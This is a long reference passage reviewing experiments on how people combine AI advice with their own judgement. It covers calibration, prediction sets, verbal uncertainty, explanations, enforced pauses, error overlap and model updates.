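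Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibrating the scores separately within several groups, in this case the levels of the user's own confidence. In the example, patients who used to score 60% would now score 30% if the doctor was doubtful about them and 90% if she was hopeful, and the rest would score 40%. The doctor would then be right to treat everyone who scores above 35%. However, she would have to state her confidence before seeing a score, and the developer would need records of users' confidence alongside the true outcomes, which an ordinary held-out data set does not include.

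### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 Americans to see whether alignment matters in practice. Participants had judged when paintings were made, whether online comments were sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or how much a person earned, and had stated their confidence before and after seeing a model's score. As the theory assumes, their confidence rose more when the score was higher. The scores were almost perfectly aligned on the city task and badly misaligned on the income task. People with the model did better than people alone on all four tasks, but they beat the model alone only on the city task.

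The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the authors ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports their follow-up experiment, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw a confidence score for red and could revise their guess.

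Three groups of about 100 players saw the same calibrated scores but different cards. One group saw cards that hid what the score had missed, which produced poor alignment. If the pile was redder than the score suggested, these players saw extra black cards. Another group saw cards that exaggerated what the score had missed, and the third saw a fair sample. In rounds where a player's first guess was not the best bet, the two better-aligned groups ended on the best bet at least 15 percentage points more often.

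That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the groups also differed in what they knew. The theoretical limit on how well a monotone player could do was almost the same in all three groups, so it can't account for the 15 points. A fourth group provides a better test, because its players saw the same misleading deals as the poorly aligned group but with scores that the researchers had recalibrated using data from 302 other players. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the best bet about 2 percentage points more often. So far, realigned scores seem to help slightly, with strong evidence for the gain where the first guess had been good but weak evidence where it had been bad.

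Alignment might matter more to people who use a model for a long time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly a user could learn the best policy from experience. They measure regret, the total value lost over *T* decisions compared with always using the best policy. If the user's confidence has |H| levels and the model's score has |B| possible values, then without alignment the worst-case regret of any learner grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × *T*). With perfect alignment, a simple learning rule keeps worst-case regret to the order of √(|H| × *T* × log *T*), a bound that doesn't depend on the number of possible scores.

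A user with three levels of confidence and a model with 100 possible scores produce 300 combinations. Without alignment, the user can't infer the right decision for one combination from the right decision for another. With alignment, the user only has to find three cut-offs in the model's score, one for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments and found that assuming perfect alignment could help even when it held only roughly. However, they didn't test human learners, and the algorithms learned the true outcome after every decision, which many users never do.

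### Letting software combine the judgements

If people find it hard to weigh a score against their own judgement, software could do it for them. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse two ways to do this, with mostly negative results. In the first, a program combines the person's answer with the model's probabilities. The answer alone doesn't show how sure the person was, so the program loses part of what the person knows, and the combined probabilities are not calibrated for the distinctions the person can make.

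A standard formula for combining a person's prediction with a model's assumes that their errors are independent. When both have looked at the same picture, the formula counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. Researchers tested it on 28,997 classifications of images by 145 people, and the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions. They then simulated a person who knew only a patient's age and sex and the position of a skin lesion, while the model was given only the image of the lesion. In that case, better calibration improved the combined predictions.

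The second way is delegation, in which a program assigns each case to the person or the model. The program has to identify the cases that the person would handle better. If the person's advantage comes from information the program doesn't have, such as a conversation with the patient, it will sometimes assign cases to the wrong one. Even if the model is calibrated, it is still necessary to find out what its users know.

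### Overstating confidence on purpose

The approaches so far aim to give users true probabilities. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested false ones on the same four kinds of task, which involved paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice as a marker on the scale, and could then adjust the pointer. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI model. Its ECE was 0.074, which counts as roughly calibrated.

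In the first round, people changed their answers in response to the advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a statistical model of when people respond to advice and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence scores that would make people's final answers most accurate. For a score above 50%, the distorted value is

1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β))

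where *L* is the log-odds of the original score, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0 the score stays as it was. Raising α stretches the scores towards certainty, and β sets a minimum. If β is 1, for example, advice that is barely better than a coin toss appears with a confidence of 73%. The best distortion had a large β, which suggests that people ignored advice unless it looked fairly confident.

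The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the distorted scores. The distorted scores led to more accurate final answers on nearly all tasks. When the researchers repeated the test in Britain with two of the tasks, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that overstating the AI's confidence can mislead users, and they write that their method is not suitable for practical use. They say they wanted to show why developers should take human behaviour into account. They also describe the distortion as a nudge, because people don't absorb the full meaning of a figure like 0.7. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify overstating confidence to a doctor who is responsible for the decision.

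In the study, the advice was right between 78% and 90% of the time, and people alone between 64% and 73%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. The same treatment could lead experts who are sometimes better than the model to make worse decisions, but the study did not include any such experts. Participants also did not learn whether the advice had been right. Users who do find out would notice that predictions marked 95% are wrong more than 5% of the time, and might stop believing any of the scores.

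The finding still counts against the assumption that better calibration automatically means better decisions. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, an experiment by Cao and others also counts against it, since people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. Multicalibration also adapts the score to the person, but the displayed score remains true. This makes it the more defensible of the two methods, even though its measured benefit is smaller.

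### Showing several possible answers

A model can also indicate uncertainty by listing more than one answer. A skin-cancer model might show "melanoma" when its confidence is high and "melanoma, mole or keratosis" when it is low. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. In its simplest form, the developer takes labelled cases that the model was not trained on and looks at the probability the model gave to each correct answer. The developer then finds the cut-off that 90% of those correct answers pass. For a new case, the screen lists every answer that passes the same cut-off.

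Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction sets in a preregistered randomised controlled trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guaranteed rate of containing the answer. Conformal sets are larger when the model is less certain, and this variation in size probably helped. The comparison does not show whether prediction sets are better than ordinary confidence scores.

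Prediction sets may not always help people make decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A doctor who sees three diagnoses without probabilities knows that the model is uncertain, but not how to choose between them. On a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers in it tells her only that the model is uncertain. Sets that contain the right answer in 90% of all cases may also do so 97% of the time for common conditions and 70% for rare ones.

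### Uncertainty in words

Language models usually answer in sentences without a confidence score, so readers have to judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. Internally, the model does have something like a confidence score, because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

Steyvers and colleagues compared this internal confidence with what readers infer. They used three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and 301 participants in all. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

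Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations mostly overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Most of the models' information about which answers to doubt did not reach the readers.

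In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers adjusted their estimates appropriately to the wording. But they also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them spot wrong answers. Similarly, in the hotel study, randomly shaded words made predictions more persuasive.

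Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate. Most readers lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they correctly doubted. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues encountered the same obstacle with numerical scores.

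Expressions of doubt can improve decisions in other settings. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that gave answers in the style of a language model. When the engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

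Even among first-person phrases, small changes of wording can affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different openings. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", though most writers would treat those two phrases as interchangeable. A developer who wants the wording to convey a 70% chance can't choose it by intuition, and Kim and colleagues recommend testing such phrases with users before deploying language models at scale.

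## Explanations of model predictions

A moderator who sees a low confidence score knows to be careful but not what to look for, so designers add explanations. Suppose a model predicts that a hotel review is deceptive, and the screen highlights only the hotel's name. The moderator can see that a name is no reason to call a review fake, so she disregards the prediction. If the screen instead highlights praise for a rooftop pool that she knows the hotel doesn't have, she accepts the prediction.

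An explanation may fail to help a moderator correct the model's mistakes. It may not reflect what the prediction is based on. She may not read it, or may not recognise bad reasoning when she does. If there are more than two options, she may also reject the model's answer without having a better one.

### What explanations look like

The most common kind of explanation highlights the features that most influenced the prediction, as Lai and Tan's heatmaps did with words. For a loan application, the screen might mark income and credit history. Many models are too complex for anyone to identify these features directly, so developers use methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The highlights then come from the simple model, so they only approximate what influenced the complex one.

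Other explanations show similar past cases, such as earlier applicants with comparable debts and whether they repaid, and the user judges how similar they are. Others are written arguments in ordinary language, which language models now produce easily. Researchers have also tried rules ("reject if income is below this level") and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

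Cau and Spano (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 people to decide eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one kind of explanation. Highlighted features, which researchers have studied most, did not improve accuracy. Counterfactuals did, mainly because people followed the model more when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand. Evidence on explanations that show similar cases is mixed. Cau and Spano cite an experiment on predicting incomes in which examples helped people when the AI was right, and one on stock trading in which people were more likely to follow confident but wrong advice when it came with examples than with other explanations.

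### When people are as accurate as the model

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when they were shown explanations of a model's predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in these experiments, the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by making people agree with the model more often, as in the hotel study.

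Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model did about equally well. Some participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. People in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews, and the model scored 84% on the chosen reviews. Other participants answered 20 logic questions written for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which people had scored 67% and the model 65%. Participants who got more than 90% of the reviews right earned a bonus, which they could not get by copying the model. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

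All participants with AI help saw the model's prediction and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. Those who saw only the prediction and score got 89% of the beer reviews right, beating both the model and the 82% scored by people working without AI. Those who also saw highlights supporting the model's answer got 88%. The difference was not significant, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than those from LIME.

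These averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and they accepted its recommendations more readily in both cases. On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, people shown the explanation did about 5% better than those shown only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on that task and so learned to rely on it less.

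The participants' comments help explain the results. Of the participants whose comments were sampled, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to check the model's reasoning, and 9% to skim the text. Someone who reads only the words that support a "positive" prediction can easily miss a complaint in the last sentence.

Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was below its median. People then agreed less with the low-confidence predictions, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to solve those cases themselves, and they got no extra help with the model's high-confidence mistakes.

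The law questions are a weak test of whether exposing faulty reasoning helps. The model produced no explanations for them, so one of the researchers condensed the prep book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally confident arguments for the wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants read a good argument for the wrong answer that didn't show the model's actual reasoning. The beer reviews are a fairer test because LIME at least approximates what the model did. People still followed more of the model's mistakes when shown these explanations.

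### Showing how the whole model works

Some models are simple enough to display in full, without approximation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether this helps people catch errors, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that started from a base price and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A longer version also used six other features. Some people saw these amounts, and others saw only the final prediction.

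In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing how it worked. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

All participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, although the figure might have been expected to help them catch the mistake. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave the same result.

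In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and those who saw the model's workings no longer corrected it less than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on display had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment by showing some participants a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the notice corrected the model more, and seeing its workings made no significant difference. Among those who did not get the notice, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less.

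However, transparency did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. Bansal and colleagues mention a similar case in medicine, where experts inspecting a transparent model found that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. In both cases, people had time to look for faults and examined the model as a whole. This is a good reason for developers to inspect a model's workings before deployment, even if showing them to a busy user doesn't help.

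### Why understanding and liking are poor tests

Researchers often evaluate explanations without testing the decisions people make with them. They may instead ask participants to guess the model's prediction, which is called a proxy task, or ask whether they like and trust the explanation. According to Bansal and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from proxy tasks can be misleading about real decisions, and that people may prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another.

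A proxy task focuses attention on the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision has to attend to the case and can ignore the explanation. The two tasks also test different judgements. A participant can predict exactly that the model will add $350,000 for a third bathroom without considering whether a buyer would pay it. How much people like an explanation may depend on how clear and easy it is, and a wrong prediction can come with a very clear explanation.

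Other experiments also found a mismatch between how people judge explanations and how much the explanations help them. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 53% of participants rated the researcher's highlights as useful, compared with 38% for the model's, but decisions were no more accurate with the researcher's highlights. Cau and Spano's counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but still helped participants.

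Users' confidence can also mislead developers about whether explanations help. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, finding the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a few lines written by a language model. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A developer who had only asked the students how confident they were would have thought the explanations were helping. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

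### The cost of checking

Defenders of explanations reply that people ignore them when checking takes too much work. Vasconcelos and others (2023), who ran their experiments with mazes, argue that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking one takes less effort than solving the task. Finding a way through a large maze may take several minutes, but tracing a route that someone has already drawn takes seconds, and a line through a wall is obviously wrong. Highlighted words in a review don't save this effort, because a reader can't tell whether they are representative without reading the rest of the review, which is as much work as doing the task without them.

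If the argument is right, the same person will check some explanations and skip others, so a failure with beer reviews would not show that explanations fail in general. The comments in Bansal and colleagues' study fit this, since participants were less likely to report checking the model's reasoning on the law questions, where checking was harder. Cau and Spano report that Vasconcelos and others found no evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking over-relied less on the AI in the hard mazes when they had explanations, possibly because the mazes were so hard that most people followed the AI anyway.

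### Reasons written by language models

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The questions were chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answer either alone or with one kind of support.

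| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to score above the model's own 60%. In the same paper's test of 100 students on visual puzzles, those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The results may differ because readers can compare a written argument with the question line by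 line, but have to turn an account of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

The format alone can't explain the result, because the expert's explanations were also written arguments about the same kind of question and helped much less. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, so some had been written to make wrong answers sound reasonable. The groups were small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

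The effort of checking explanations may account for these results, but researchers could use it to explain almost any result if they judge afterwards how hard the checking was. In a stronger test, they would time people checking each explanation and solving each problem alone, then use the difference to predict where explanations will help.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Kim and others found that people largely notice when a language model's answer is inconsistent but are less sensitive to whether it is correct. A reader can find a contradiction on the page, but needs outside knowledge to spot a false statement that fits with everything around it. In a study of 604 people, Chen and colleagues found that a short video presenting language models as machines made viewers less likely to rely on inconsistent answers.

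Citing a source should make a false statement easier to detect, since the reader can compare the claim with the document. This only helps if the reader opens the link, and citations may also reassure people who never check them.

### Making people think first

If people don't check advice on their own, designers can try to make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements. The system might delay its advice, show it only on request, or ask people to commit to an answer before seeing it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for an answer first reduced over-reliance more than an ordinary explanation did.

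The drawback was that people also reported less trust in the system. The participants were planning meals, for instance by swapping ingredients to cut carbohydrates. According to Cau and Spano, people who enjoy effortful thinking generally did better at the task, even though they preferred the simpler explanations. Others found the task more demanding and the system more complex. Such measures may therefore be most helpful to people who are already inclined to think carefully.

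The 2021 experiment compared answering first with seeing advice and an explanation together. Spillner and colleagues point out that some of the apparent benefit of answering first could have come from explanations increasing over-reliance in the comparison group. They therefore varied independently whether people answered before seeing the advice and whether the advice came with an explanation. The 298 people who completed the study predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Half answered before seeing the advice and then made a final choice.

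People who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted significantly more of its wrong advice, whether or not they saw explanations, and took about 16 minutes on average instead of 14. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first choice left people more open to the AI's suggestion. The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, but they could not have revealed a systematic flaw because the software picked the three facts that best supported whatever the AI had answered.

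Evidence on whether people should answer before seeing the AI's prediction is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, and another in which answering first improved decisions. Their own result is based on four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant, and participants had no money at stake and received no feedback during the task. Despite these limits, the result is enough reason not to treat a compulsory first answer as a safe default.

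A pause after the advice has worked better, at least against over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions each, with feedback after every one, and rate their trust in the AI out of ten as they went. When trust was above eight, some participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide, and they followed fewer wrong recommendations. When trust was below five, others saw the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but this did not reduce under-reliance. The two delays are not directly comparable, because only the first gave people time to consider the advice.

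In the same series of experiments, explanations helped when Srinivasan and Thomason matched them to people's trust in the AI. Giving people with low trust reasons for the AI's answer cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and giving people with high trust reasons it might be wrong cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The participants included doctors making diagnoses, who had rejected 68% of correct advice that contradicted them when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Showing supporting reasons every time brought no similar benefit and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. The supporting reasons also came with a 15-second wait, which may explain part of their effect.

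To use this method at work, a system would need an estimate of how much its user trusts it at each moment. Participants reported their trust after every question, which few doctors would have time to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of the interaction instead, but none reliably identified when it was high or low.

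## Why a person and a model together can do worse than the model

Confidence scores, explanations and enforced pauses are all meant to change which recommendations people follow. How much people's choices must change before the team does better than the model alone depends on how often the person and the model disagree, and on which of them is right when they do.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a moderator and a model each judge the same 100 reviews as genuine or fake, with these invented results.

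| Who is right | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 |
| Only the moderator | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The model scores 80 and the moderator 70. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 90. That person would still get the last ten reviews wrong, because the model and the moderator give the same wrong answer on them.

Now let the moderator see the model's predictions. If she never abandons an answer that the model shares, only the 30 disagreements matter. Write *a* for the rate at which she follows the model when only it is right, and *b* for the rate at which she follows it when only she is right. (In the formula at the start of this reference, *a* stood for the model's accuracy.) The team scores

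60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *b*).

Suppose a user would get 70 cases right alone and the model would get 80. Both are right on 60 cases, only the model is right on 20, and only the user is right on 10. If she follows the model on 70% of both kinds of disagreement, she gets 77 right, which is seven more than she would get alone but three fewer than she would get by always copying the model. If she follows it on 90% of the cases where only it is right and 50% of those where only she is, she gets 83 right, three more than the model.

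To beat the model, the team has to score more than 80:

60 + 20*a* + 10 − 10*b* > 80
20*a* > 10 + 10*b*
*a* > 0.5 + 0.5*b*

To beat the model, a moderator who gives in to half of the wrong predictions must therefore accept more than 75% of the right ones. Even if she never gives in to a wrong prediction, she must accept more than half of the right ones, because she has 20 chances to lose a point by overriding the model and only ten to gain one. Beating her own score of 70 is much easier, since *a* only has to be more than half of *b*.

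*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated these rates from ten datasets, including the hotel, beer and book reviews from earlier experiments. Only the model was right in 21% of cases and only the person in 13%, close to the invented example. People switched to the model's answer in 34% of the cases where only the model was right and in 20% of those where only they were right. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they mostly kept their own answers. In the example, those switching rates would give a team score of 74.8, about halfway between the moderator's score and the model's.

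### Shared mistakes and unequal partners

If the moderator can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, *a* equals *b* and the formula becomes 70 + 10*a*. Her score with the model is then her score alone plus a fraction *a* of the gap between them, so she can't beat the model. To beat it, she has to follow right predictions more often than wrong ones, and how much this helps depends on how many mistakes she and the model share. In the next table, the model still scores 80 and the moderator 70, but the number of shared mistakes varies.

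| Neither right | Only the model right | Only the moderator right | Best possible score | Team if *a* = *b* = 0.7 | Team if *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 77 | 87 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 77 | 83 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 77 | 79 |

In the bottom row the moderator is never right when the model is wrong, so nothing she does can improve on it.

A wider gap in accuracy also makes the model harder to beat. Suppose the developer raises the model's score to 90, so that only the model is right on 25 reviews, only the moderator on five, and neither on five. The moderator who scored 83 with the old model now scores 90 if she keeps the same rates. Her decisions are much better, but she no longer improves on the model's score. If she still accepted half of the wrong predictions that contradict her, she would have to accept more than 90% of the right ones to beat the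 model.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how many shared mistakes are too many. They measure shared mistakes by the correlation between the two partners' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. In the original example it is about 0.22. They assume that each partner's evidence follows a normal distribution, and that any rule for combining the two answers uses only those answers and each partner's confidence. Under these assumptions, they derive a correlation above which no such rule can beat the better partner. As errors become more correlated, the remaining disagreements are increasingly cases where both partners have weak evidence, so their confidence is a poor guide to which of them is right.

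The idea is useful, but developers shouldn't rely on the paper's numbers. Its simple formula puts the threshold at roughly the partners' shared accuracy, but this holds only when that accuracy is close to 50%, and Guo and colleagues illustrate it with partners who are 80% accurate. They also write that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, although the formula would allow a correlation close to 1. In their test on image classification, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average over the better partner, and pairs above it gained almost nothing. But they count 4,000 pairs, and the 145 people and 20 models they describe could form only 2,900. The results also come from combining answers by formula, so they don't show what people do with advice. The theory doesn't cover discussion either, which may lead two partners to an answer that neither had at first.

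### Counting the same evidence twice

People and models often share mistakes because they use the same evidence. A moderator may doubt a review because it never describes the room, then grow more certain when the model flags it too. If the model flagged it for the same omission, she has learned nothing new. Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat overlapping sources as independent.

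Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyze how a team performs when the person neglects the overlap between her evidence and the model's. In their theory, a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the evidence consists of separate clues whose strengths are normally distributed. The person and the model each have some of the clues, and the overlap is the share of the model's clues that the person also has. She multiplies the model's evidence by a weight that represents her trust, then adds it to her own. Kong and colleagues prove that someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would always do at least as well as the better of the person and the model alone, so if the team does worse, the cause is how she combines the evidence.

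Someone who ignores the overlap can do worse than she would alone. The clues she shares with the model count twice and her other clues count once, so her judgement tilts towards the shared ones. A weak model adds too little new evidence to make up for this. For a person who is right 70% of the time, gives the model full weight and already has 90% of its clues, the formulas imply that the team beats both her and the model alone only when the model's accuracy is between about 68% and 71%. If the model is less accurate than that, she would do better alone, and if it is more accurate, it would do better without her. If she has only half of its clues, the team does best with any model up to about 75% accurate.

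When a person and a model share much of the same evidence, making a very weak model stronger can at first lower the team's accuracy, because the person counts more evidence twice. Some distrust of the model then protects her, but it also leads her to make too little use of a strong model's advice. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to supply what people lack, even if the model's own accuracy doesn't rise.

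However, double counting probably explains little of Kong and colleagues' own data. They used ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from one of two older language models. People scored 61.2% alone and 85.1% with GPT-4o, which scored 88.4% by itself. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, people scored 79.5%, about the same as the model's 78.7%. Kong and colleagues estimate that people already had only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The larger problem was that people gave the models' answers about a quarter of the weight they deserved.

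Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule beat the real participants by 2.6 points, mainly by following the model more often. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the participants. They could read the model's reasoning, and with the weaker model, reading it apparently helped them more than a better weighting of the two answers would have.

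### Learning where a model fails

People who use a model for long enough may learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or pressed a button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was the better choice only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made the rule for defects random so that players could learn when Marvin failed but could not learn to spot defects themselves.

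Marvin made its mistakes on particular kinds of object, such as small circles. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Players earned more when the mistakes fitted one description ("red and square") than when they fitted two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They also earned less when objects had more visible features, since there were more patterns to consider.

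Randomness in Marvin's errors made them harder still to learn. When Marvin failed on most objects that fitted the pattern but never on others, players improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the rest, only about half of the players' choices were right, and practice barely helped. Bansal and colleagues conclude that teams can perform differently with two equally accurate models. They advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can predict.

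Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, so the figures probably overstate how well people learn. Players also found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, which users in many jobs never find out.

### Updates that make the team worse

People's knowledge of a model can become outdated when the developer replaces it. Suppose a moderator handles 100 reviews, 60 long and 40 short. The old model is right on all the long reviews and half the short ones, so it scores 80 on its own. The moderator has learned to follow the model on long reviews and to judge the short ones herself. She gets 28 of the short ones right, so the team scores 88.

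The new model is right on 54 long reviews and 32 short ones, so its own score rises to 86. If the moderator keeps her habits, she accepts six new mistakes on long reviews and gains nothing from the improvement on short ones, so the team's score falls to 82. Once she notices the change, she may do best to follow the new model everywhere, but that gives her only 86. The team scored higher with the old model, even though it made more mistakes, because she knew where to expect them.

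Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it preserves what users have learned. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right, which in the example is at most 74 out of 80. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty during training for mistakes that the old version didn't make, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, warns that a more accurate but incompatible update can make the team perform worse.

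A developer who tested the updated model alone would report a six-point gain. To find the loss, the developer would have to test it with people who had used the old version, because new users have no habits to unlearn.

### The pooled evidence

The arithmetic shows that teams can fall below the model, but not how often they do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*:

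*g* = *J* × (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / *s*

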